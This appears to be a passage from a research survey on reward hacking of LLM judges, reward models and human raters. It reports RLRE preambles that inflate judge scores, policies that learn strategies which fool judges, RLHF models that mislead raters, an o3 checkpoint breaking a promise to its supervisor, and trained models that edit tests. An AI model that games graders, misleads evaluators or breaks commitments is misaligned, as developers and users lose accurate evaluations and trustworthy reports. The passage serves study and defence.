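The human ratings don't refute this, because the raters scored each answer separately and had instructions to be as objective as possible and to take correctness into account. People who choose between two answers, as they do when producing data for a reward model, might well pick the tidier of two wrong solutions to the triangle problem, even if they didn't think it was any better.

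*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing answers with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. On 30 such pairs, two human annotators preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate at 53%. With 60 human choices, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so people may prefer Markdown slightly or not at all. Even the top of that range, about 69%, is below the rates of the other four judges.

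Command R+ was not among the five, and Markdown is only one part of layout. Still, the result fits the earlier finding in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models often give such features more weight than people do. The most plausible reading is that the generator found a weak human preference that the judge exaggerates. Optimizing heavily for such a preference can raise a judge's score a lot while people hardly notice any benefit.

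So the title is accurate about the judge's preferences but mostly unsupported about human ones. Two simple experiments would help settle this. The first is to convert all the answers to plain text and grade them again. If the gain disappeared, layout would be the cause, and if it survived, the judge must also be rewarding something in the wording. The second is to show people the answers side by side and ask which they prefer. Alazraki and colleagues report neither experiment and offer the layout explanation only as a hypothesis.

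The same gap between scores and quality could appear if RLRE were used to reduce toxicity or bias, as has been suggested. If a toxicity classifier replaced the judge, training could produce text whose toxicity the classifier underestimates, and the score would improve while readers found the answers just as offensive. A good score from the grader used in training would therefore not be enough to show that the method had worked.

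### Other candidates, judges and benchmarks

A generator trained with one candidate model also raises the scores of others, though usually by less. Command R7B gained 0.64 points from the preambles tuned for it, 0.39 from those tuned for Command R, and 0.11 from those tuned for Llama. Command R gained 0.18 points from the preambles tuned for Command R7B and 0.14 from those tuned for Llama.

Llama scored almost the same regardless of which model generated its preambles. It scored 8.22 with its own unreadable preambles, and 8.21 and 8.19 with the readable ones from the two Command generators. This is the closest the paper comes to a fair comparison, because the candidate model stays the same, and it does not support the idea that restricting preambles to ordinary language limits performance.

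Transfer between judges is more important in practice, since an attacker may not know which judge will do the grading. Alazraki and colleagues had three judges that played no part in training grade Command R7B's answers:

| Judge | No attack | Best earlier attack | Trained preambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 7.71 | 8.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.39 | 6.71 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.18 | 9.44 |

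The gains of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.42 are between half and about three quarters of the gain with Command R+. None of the earlier attacks raised the score GPT-4o-mini gave, and padding the answers lowered it to 5.61. The human experts rated answers from the same candidate and did not count the changes as an improvement. Judges from three companies still gave higher scores for them, which suggests a taste that many judges share. By contrast, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) found in *Turning Bias into Bugs* that the style preferences their attack learned were largely specific to each judge, apart from a shared taste for length.

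The three judges are all older and fairly small models. A stronger one gave a less clear result on Arena-Hard, where the judge compares each answer with another model's and the final score runs from 0 to 100. With Command R+ as the judge, preambles raised Command R7B's score from 58.3 to 61.8. With GPT-4, the benchmark's usual judge at the time, they raised it from 27.6 to 28.8. Alazraki and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this 1.2-point gain is within the variation between runs, but in the main text they count it as evidence that the method generalises. The effect clearly carries over to a new benchmark with the old judge, but it is not yet known whether it holds when both change.

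### What follows for leaderboards

The gains are large enough to change a ranking. On MT-Bench, Command R7B with preambles (7.93) overtakes Command R without them (7.83), although Command R has about five times as many parameters. Command R with preambles (8.18) overtakes Llama 3.1 70B without them (8.06). Someone choosing a model from such a table could end up with one that lays out its answers better but is worse at maths.

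Inspecting the answers doesn't reliably reveal the attack. Annotators who knew about the possible attacks flagged 14% of the answers written with preambles and 12% of ordinary ones, and an automatic filter for unusual text missed 90% of the preamble answers. Keeping the judge's identity secret doesn't help much either, because the attack also works on judges that weren't used in training. Better safeguards measure something that changing an answer's layout can't affect.

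When a question has a correct answer, a program can check it and the leaderboard can publish the result next to the judge's score. In this case, the maths score nearly doubled while accuracy stayed flat, which would have been an obvious warning. But maths and reasoning make up only a quarter of MT-Bench, and Alazraki and colleagues regard the other subjects as impossible to verify automatically or too hard to verify reliably.

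People can grade a random sample of answers from every model without knowing which model wrote them. The useful measure is the change in the gap between judge and human scores, because some judges are more generous than people. Command R+ already scored answers about 1.1 points above the human average before the attack, and the preambles widened the gap to 1.7. The uncertainty in the 240 ratings shows that a few dozen answers would not be enough to detect this change.

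Safety testing gives another reason to keep people involved. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tracked attacks on language models as the attacks were optimised, and found that human ratings of the outputs' harmfulness stayed mostly flat. The judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so the parallel with RLRE is loose. But the judges were close to chance at recognising harmful outputs under attack, and researchers needed human labels to discover this.

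A leaderboard score reflects both a model and its system prompt, so developers should publish both and say whether a second model writes the prompt. Using a system prompt is not improper in itself, since most commercial products have one. But disclosure alone would probably not reveal an attack, because the Command generators' preambles mostly read like ordinary exam advice. The leaderboard's operators would need to run each model with and without its prompt and report both scores. For models they can reach only through the developer's servers, they would have to trust that the disclosure is complete.

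Another option is to remove the influence of style from the scores. Some leaderboards estimate how many points come from features such as length and headings, then subtract them. Yang and colleagues tried this on scores that their style attack had inflated, and the correction hardly changed them. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before the judge sees them, or telling the judge to disregard formatting. A common format would remove bold headings like those in the triangle example, but it would leave the numbered reasoning and the confident conclusion. It would also remove tables and lists that readers find useful, so the people who run a leaderboard would have to decide whether presentation should count toward the score.

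### Judges that resist style

Changing the judge's prompt can reduce style bias a little. Soumik measured this bias as the share of verdicts for the Markdown version minus the share for plain prose, so 0 means no preference. When he asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, the bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A more elaborate method added a rubric and ran each comparison in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's style bias was 0.73, slightly higher than with the basic prompt.

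Zhou and colleagues went further and trained judges to ignore irrelevant features. Their test, JudgeBiasBench, starts with pairs of answers in which people have identified the better one. For stylistic features, a rewriting model adds the feature to the worse answer and removes it from the better one, while trying to keep everything else the same. The test measures the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong.

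When the pairs were altered, the share of correct verdicts that existing judges lost ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a model built specifically for judging. Attractive formatting flipped more verdicts than most features did, including 22.1% of Claude's correct ones. Accuracy on unaltered pairs was a poor guide to robustness. Two reward models were both right on about 83% of those pairs, but one lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the other 11.4%.

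Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write plausible but faulty training answers that each displayed one of the irrelevant features. After a second check, they discarded the 11.9% of cases in which the original good answer was no longer clearly better. They then used reinforcement learning to train a judge that reasons in writing, rewarding it for correct verdicts. They trained a second version, which only gives scores, to rank the good answer above several faulty ones at once.

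| Judge built on Qwen2.5-7B | Correct verdicts flipped |
|---|---|
| Written judge, untrained | 26.9% |
| Written judge, same training without the special data | 20.7% |
| Written judge, with the special data | 10.8% |
| Scoring judge, standard training | 33.3% |
| Scoring judge, with the special data | 12.2% |

Adding the special data to the training modestly lowered the written judge's scores on general benchmarks, from 80.4% to 79.7% on RewardBench and from 53.4% to 49.7% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions.

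The judges may have learned to treat added stylistic features as a sign of a bad answer, because the emphasised feature was always in the faulty answer in the training data. The written judge was right on 72.1% of the unaltered pairs and 77.4% of the pairs with added features, and the scoring judge was right on 75.5% and 80.5%. A judge that merely ignored the features should do about equally well on both. If the judges do penalise these features, a correct answer with good headings could lose points for them. Testing the judges on pairs in which the better answer has the headings would show whether this happens.

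These results cover only features that Zhou and colleagues chose and inserted themselves. Reinforcement learning against a repaired judge would strengthen any other features the judge still rewards, including ones nobody has listed. A harder test would be to train a new preamble generator on the repaired judge's scores, much as adversarial training does with reward models, and have people rate the highest-scoring answers.

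## What a model learns when it is trained directly on a judge or on human raters

In RLRE the candidate model stays frozen, so training can affect the judge's scores only through a preamble. Developers more often train the answering model itself on the scores. That model writes every word the judge reads, so it can adapt far more to the judge's preferences, even if no one intends to reverse-engineer them.

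Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models this way with several kinds of judge. They then graded the results with a stronger *gold judge*, whose scores the experiment treats as the truth. The gold judge had not scored any of the models' answers during training.

### A gold judge and its students

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because it shows its reasoning, the working it writes before it gives a score. The experiment ran in four steps:

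1. The gold judge gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9 to responses from a public preference dataset. Liu and colleagues started from 100,000 entries with two responses each and kept about 164,000 scored examples after filtering.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to reproduce those scores.
3. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on about 117,000 other prompts.
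4. On 1,000 further prompts, both the small judge and the gold judge scored the policies' answers.

The small judges were either non-reasoning or reasoning. Non-reasoning judges give a score immediately and were trained only on the gold judge's scores. Reasoning judges write out their reasoning before giving a score. They were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a process called distillation. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, using the reward $1-(\hat{s}-s)^2/81$, where $\hat{s}$ is the small judge's score and $s$ is the gold judge's. A score 3 points off still earns a reward of 0.89. The reinforcement learning mainly taught the reasoning judges to finish their answers in the right format.

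Liu and colleagues rewarded the policies with the judge's expected score, $\sum_x x\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the judge gives to each score $x$. If a judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reward is 7.4. Two answers that would both get a 7 can therefore earn different rewards, which avoids the ties that gave the RLRE generators no training signal. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), sampled eight answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The main runs had no KL penalty.

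### Opposite results under the gold judge

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. The gold judge's scores rose and then fell, and every policy ended in severe reward hacking. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four weights with the largest judge, and that didn't prevent the fall either.

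With the 4-billion and 8-billion reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Someone looking only at the two curves would conclude that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 of the answers and found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge consistently used one strategy to win approval without doing the task. The judge's instructions already included a rule against answers crafted to get a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

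The strategy also worked on a judge outside the experiment. On the second version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing against answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%, Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%, and a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family as the policy scored 36.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical, the policy scored only 39.1%.

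A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares two answers instead of scoring one, reached 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts after the benchmark's correction for style. Without the correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so the correction removed only a small part of the undeserved score.

The two Qwen policies did not do nearly as well on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. The judges GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models from 2025, so it is unclear how well the strategy would work on another company's judge or a newer one.

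### Reverse engineering at one remove

During training, the Llama policy received scores only from a small Qwen3 judge, which had learned gpt-oss-120b's preferences from that model's reasoning. The policy learned those preferences through the small judge and came to write answers that gpt-oss-120b rates very highly without justification.

Liu and colleagues varied the substitute to find out what made the difference. The table shows agreement with the gold judge as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

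| Small judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without distillation | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, distilled from short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Suffered most from reward hacking among the distilled 8B judges |
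| 8B, distilled from medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning on average |
| 8B, distilled from long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, distilled from long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |

Three of these judges agree with the gold judge equally well, at about 86, yet the policies trained on them turned out very differently. Training on the judge with rubrics, which had the highest agreement, still led to reward hacking. Agreement on a fixed set of ordinary responses therefore predicts poorly how a policy trained on a judge will behave.

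A likely explanation is that the 164,000 scores cover only ordinary responses, so a small judge trained only on them may score unusual responses higher than the gold judge would. A small judge that has also learned to reason like the gold judge is more likely to make the same mistake as the gold judge on an unfamiliar response. Liu and colleagues did not test this by examining the judges' internal workings, but their ablations fit this explanation well.

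Liu and colleagues found that reasoning alone was not enough. When they used an ordinary Qwen3-4B as the reasoning judge, without training it on the gold judge's data, the policies' rewards from it soon rose, but their scores from the gold judge improved only slightly. The judge's size also seems to matter. For policies trained with a distilled judge of 1.7 billion parameters, scores from the gold judge still fell, though less than for those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

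It is harder to tell how much of this preference is specific to gpt-oss-120b. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, so the policy probably found a weakness that several judges share, and distillation made the small judge match its teacher closely enough to reveal that weakness.

Developers often train with a cheap judge and check the result with an expensive one. If the cheap judge is a distilled copy of the expensive one, the check is much weaker than it looks, because both can be wrong about the same answers.

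### When the graders are people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same structure, with a reward model standing in for human raters. If the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses, a policy could learn to exploit those weaknesses in people it has never interacted with.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. One reward model for this task had learned from human ratings of such arguments, and another from 38,716 general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a model wrote a program. No large set of human ratings existed for these programs, so the researchers rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests, which roughly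 matched how raters in a pilot study had checked code.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to check the answers about stories and 10 students to check the programs. The raters had 3 minutes per answer and 10 minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether the model had been trained with RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
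|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of them more. The story model got better at inventing or selecting evidence for a wrong answer, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the number of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose far less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

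This looks like stronger evidence than the RLRE study, where expert ratings stayed flat. But later work has weakened it considerably.

### What is left of the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, examined the code and found that the story task was close to impossible. The program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before passing it to the policy. By GPT-4o's estimate, what remained was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward a correct answer only by how convincing the argument sounded. In their own rerun, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

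They then fixed the setup for the general reward model by switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, supplying the full stories and asking for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

The repair leaves the cause of the original result unclear. When Chandna and colleagues put the missing-text problems back but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and they still saw no reward hacking. So the change of model or the step-by-step reasoning must have played a part, although they blame the missing text for all of the reward hacking in the simulation. They also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. Wen and colleagues' broader complaint included models that become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

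Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that much training software cuts off long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check it. The second argument is unconvincing because the raters in their study could see the story. Three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens properly, but long enough to look up a suspicious quotation.

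The programming result has held up better. The training software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The evidence is still thin because there were only ten raters, and the rise in their errors had a p-value of 0.049.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and other studies suggest the same. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, it also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with literally true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses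 how preference data can bias a reward model, and then the policy, towards uncritical agreement.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied models rewarded only for how far they shifted a listener's beliefs. Misaligned behaviour increased substantially, because the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. A better starting model, explicit guidance on strategy and a reward that took alignment into account improved both the model's conduct and its persuasiveness. This fits Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment, in which a policy that could realistically earn the reward honestly mostly did so.

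### Learning what pays and having beliefs about the grader

None of these experiments shows that a policy knows it is being graded. A policy can learn to add headings because answers with headings earned more reward, without any knowledge of the grader. It might instead act on a belief about what its grader favours, in which case it would change its behaviour if that belief changed.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this second possibility *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking, and neither implies the other. A model that always skips difficult tests may be following a narrow habit without considering a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes good behaviour will be rewarded.

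When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the model's beliefs. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts describing what the grader and some other party prefer, and trained the model on them. The documents never described how an AI model behaves, so the model had no example to imitate. The researchers did not state the preference in a prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

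The other party is essential. In early trials with only one party's preference, models often assumed that everyone else agreed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, decided that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. So the final version sets two parties against each other and trains two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite, while the other copy's documents reverse this. The measure is

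$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where each rate is how often that copy's output shows $f$. If a model writes double quotation marks 80% of the time when it believes the grader wants them and the user doesn't, and 30% of the time when it believes the reverse, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the user has a negative gap.

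The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the trend was clear on some tests and weak or mixed on others. Results changed much less for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law.

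In a harder test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then received a task that required it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
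|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. It may have already assumed that finishing the task would be rewarded, so only the opposite belief changed its behaviour. It could be very honest, but mostly when it believed the grader cared about honesty.

Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, the model that served as Liu's gold judge, on coding tasks that it could pass by editing the tests. The trained version's average grader gap on one coding habit was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, and Redwood had independently judged that this model developed a weaker inclination to cheat.

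Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time. But on three other tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The rise during training was observed in one run of one model family, and the fake documents may have changed more than the beliefs they targeted. There is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning *can* make a model more sensitive to its grader's wishes, but little evidence of how often this happens.

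Liu's Llama policy has not had this test, so it may hold a belief about judges or only have a habit that happened to earn reward. The difference matters for recovering a preference function from a trained policy. If the policy has a habit, an investigator has to infer the rule from many examples of its writing, while a belief might be something the model can state. Models do sometimes write such beliefs down. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. But a model can act on such a belief without mentioning it, and the belief can be wrong.

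Auditors can practise on a model whose objective is already known. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released such a model, which exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. It recreates a model that four teams investigated in an earlier auditing exercise.

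## Using a trained attacker to repair a reward model

When a reward model gives a bad answer a high score, developers can retrain it on that example. Collecting enough of these examples is hard because ordinary training produces them only when it goes wrong, and someone then has to separate them from good answers with similar scores. Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, automated both tasks in a method called Adv-RM. They use reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a policy meant solely to find these bad answers, and a second reward model replaces human raters in identifying them.

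### The attacker's reward

The *target* is the reward model under repair. The attacker earns most for a response that the target scores highly and the second model scores poorly. Bukharin and colleagues rescale both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then define the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

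where $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$, which is 25 in the experiments, is a heavy penalty for responses that miss the threshold.

With $\lambda = 1.5$ and a threshold of 0, a response that scores 2.0 with the target and −1.5 with the second model gets a reward of $2.0 + 1.5 \times 1.5 = 4.25$. If both models score it 2.0, the reward is $2.0 - 3.0 = -1.0$, so the attacker learns to avoid it, even if the response is terrible and both models are wrong. The attacker therefore misses faults that both models share. A response that the target scores at −0.5 gets a reward of −25.5, whatever the second model's score.

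With $\lambda = 1$, the reward would be the difference between the scores. A response with scores of 5 and 2 would then get the same reward as one with scores of 1 and −2, although both models rate the first one as good. With $\lambda = 1.5$, their rewards are 2 and 4. Bukharin and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from 8, 10 and 12. At 10, a one-point drop in the second model's score raises the reward as much as a ten-point rise in the target's. In practice, the attacker mostly searches for text that the second model scores very low, and the threshold limits it to text that the target still scores high.

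### How often the attack succeeds

In a synthetic test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model, whose preferences were treated as correct. It relabelled a public set of comparisons, and two 8-billion-parameter reward models were trained on the new labels, each with the data in a different order. An attack succeeds if the target scores the attacker's response above an ordinary one and the gold model scores it below. The strict version requires the target to score the response above average and the gold model to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.

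| Method, on 128 test prompts | Success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing words with synonyms (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary training on the target's scores, continued for too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary training produced low figures. A policy trained for too long on the target's scores often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting, so it exploited the target without producing clear examples of bad text. On the training prompts, Adv-RM's strict success rate was 92.9%. It fell to 16.4% when both models' scores had equal weight and to zero without the threshold.

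Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large reward models that were near the top of RewardBench. Four people compared 50 pairs of responses per method without knowing which method had produced each response, and two language models also served as judges. The last three columns show how often each judge confirmed that the attacker's response was worse.

| Target | Second model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
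|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | In-house model | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The faults are surprisingly crude. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation. The 24% figure stands out. Bukharin and colleagues warn that language-model judges may be vulnerable to the same attacks as the target, and here the judge and the target are both Llama models.

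The attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one reward model to another, whereas RLRE's preambles raised scores from several judges. This weak transfer doesn't show that reward models have few faults in common, because the attacker targeting the 340-billion-parameter model lost reward for any output the 70-billion-parameter model scored highly. Its attacks were therefore unlikely to work on both.

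### When disagreement is a sign of poor quality

Adv-RM relies on disagreement between reward models to detect bad text. In the synthetic test, Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between this disagreement and the gold score. It was −0.05, practically zero, for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the attacker's responses.

A little algebra suggests why. The two scores can be written as $R_1 = q + u_1$ and $R_2 = q + u_2$, where $q$ is the response's quality and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the models' separate errors. Quality cancels in the difference, leaving $u_1 - u_2$, which is mostly noise among ordinary responses. But the target's score for the attacker's responses stays in its normal range however bad the text gets. If that score stays near $s$, the difference is about $s - q - u_2$, which grows as quality falls. Detection then depends entirely on the second model, which can detect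 bad text only because it doesn't share the target's error.

A common defence against reward hacking subtracts a penalty for disagreement from every reward during training. That penalty would add noise for most responses, so Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement only to collect extreme examples. They keep a response if it passes the threshold and its disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

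### The repair

Each example becomes a new comparison in the training data. The attacker's response is the rejected answer, and the chosen answer is an ordinary response to the same prompt that the target reward model scores above average. No person labels these pairs. The usual training loss then trains the reward model to score the ordinary response higher.

Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch. Then they train a new attacker against it and repeat the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeds. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policies worse, perhaps because the attacker's responses are too alike.

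They then trained policies on the repaired reward models. In the synthetic test, the gold score rose and mostly stayed up, whereas with a conventional reward model it fell back. With real preference data, policies stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. A conventional run in that setup peaked at around 80 steps, so three times as long is about 240 steps, which may be too few to expose a fault that takes longer to find. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained on reasoning judges needed 700 steps or more before their scores rose sharply, although step counts from different setups aren't strictly comparable.

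The repair hardly raised the best quality that a policy reached, and Bukharin and colleagues say the benefit is mainly robustness. The repaired reward model scored 84.0 on RewardBench, against 83.3 for the conventional one, with a gain on difficult chat questions and a slight loss on easy ones. A developer who can stop training at the right moment therefore gains little from Adv-RM, but that moment is hard to identify in practice because the reward keeps rising. The whole procedure takes 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. RRM, which adds answers to unrelated prompts as extra comparisons, takes less compute and also did quite well, though its training was less stable.

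Bukharin and colleagues report repairing only 8-billion-parameter reward models, not any of the three large ones. They also used models rather than people to grade the final policies, and one of the graders, Llama 405B, had missed most of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model.

### What a failed attack proves

An attack can fail because the target has no faults left or because the attacker can't find them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that nobody had tested Adv-RM's repaired models against standard attacks. Their own experiments on reward models and search engines' ranking models give reason to doubt the repairs, because training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. They let each attack try 256 edited texts per step for up to 512 steps, and found that models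 could look misleadingly robust against a smaller search.

Combining several kinds of adversarial training produced reward models that resisted a wider range of attacks, and policies trained on them showed less reward hacking. This supports the general idea behind Adv-RM but suggests that its stopping rule is weak.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a repair loop with a much better source of labels, the gold reward model itself. In each round, they had the gold model compare fresh responses from the latest policy, then retrained the reward model on those comparisons. The gap between the trained model's scores and the gold scores shrank, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Their models were tiny by current standards, and the reward models had at most 160 million parameters.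 Still, if four rounds of correct labels from the gold model don't remove every exploitable error, two rounds of labels from an imperfect second model probably don't either.

The repair can also pass the second model's mistakes on to the reward model. If the second model gives low scores to good answers in an unusual style, the attacker will find such answers and the repair will label them as rejected. In the synthetic test, the gold model's scores confirmed that the attacks were bad. For the 340-billion-parameter model, people failed to confirm about a fifth of them, so a repair based on those pairs would have trained on doubtful labels.

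As the target learns to reject responses that the second model scores poorly, the two models agree more often. A failed attack is good evidence that they agree, but some of their shared judgments may be wrong.

### Errors that reward models share

The earlier algebra shows why the method cannot solve this problem. If both scores include a shared error $c$, so that $R_1 = q + c + u_1$ and $R_2 = q + c + u_2$, their difference is still $u_1 - u_2$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the general version for any number of judges. If two judges both score a response at 2, its quality could be 2, or it could be −2 with both scores 4 points too high. Because the scores are the same in both cases, telling the cases apart requires outside evidence or extra assumptions.

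Averaging the scores doesn't help either. With $J$ judges, the variance of the average error is $\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(u)/J$, so adding judges reduces only the contribution of $u$, the error they don't share, and leaves the shared error $c$ unchanged. Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they used another model as the ground truth, and they show that random errors in such a stand-in can't be distinguished from an error shared by all the judges.

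Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and made five reward models from each. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses, while those from different runs disagreed more. Groups of either kind beat a single reward model, but policies still exploited flaws that all the members shared, such as a preference for formulaic answers. The two reward models in Adv-RM's synthetic test had the same base model and the same data, so they were about as similar as a pair can be. The attacker's perfect score there shows that even such similar models have many errors they don't share, but it doesn't measure the errors they have in common.

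A second reward model from a different family would expose more than one from the same family. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Llama favour words about freedom and achievement, while those built on Gemma favour words about love and relationships. The difference persisted even when they trained both on the same preference data. An attacker that looks for text the two models score differently could find this bias by comparing a Gemma-based model with a Llama-based one, but not by comparing two Llama-based models, because both would share it.

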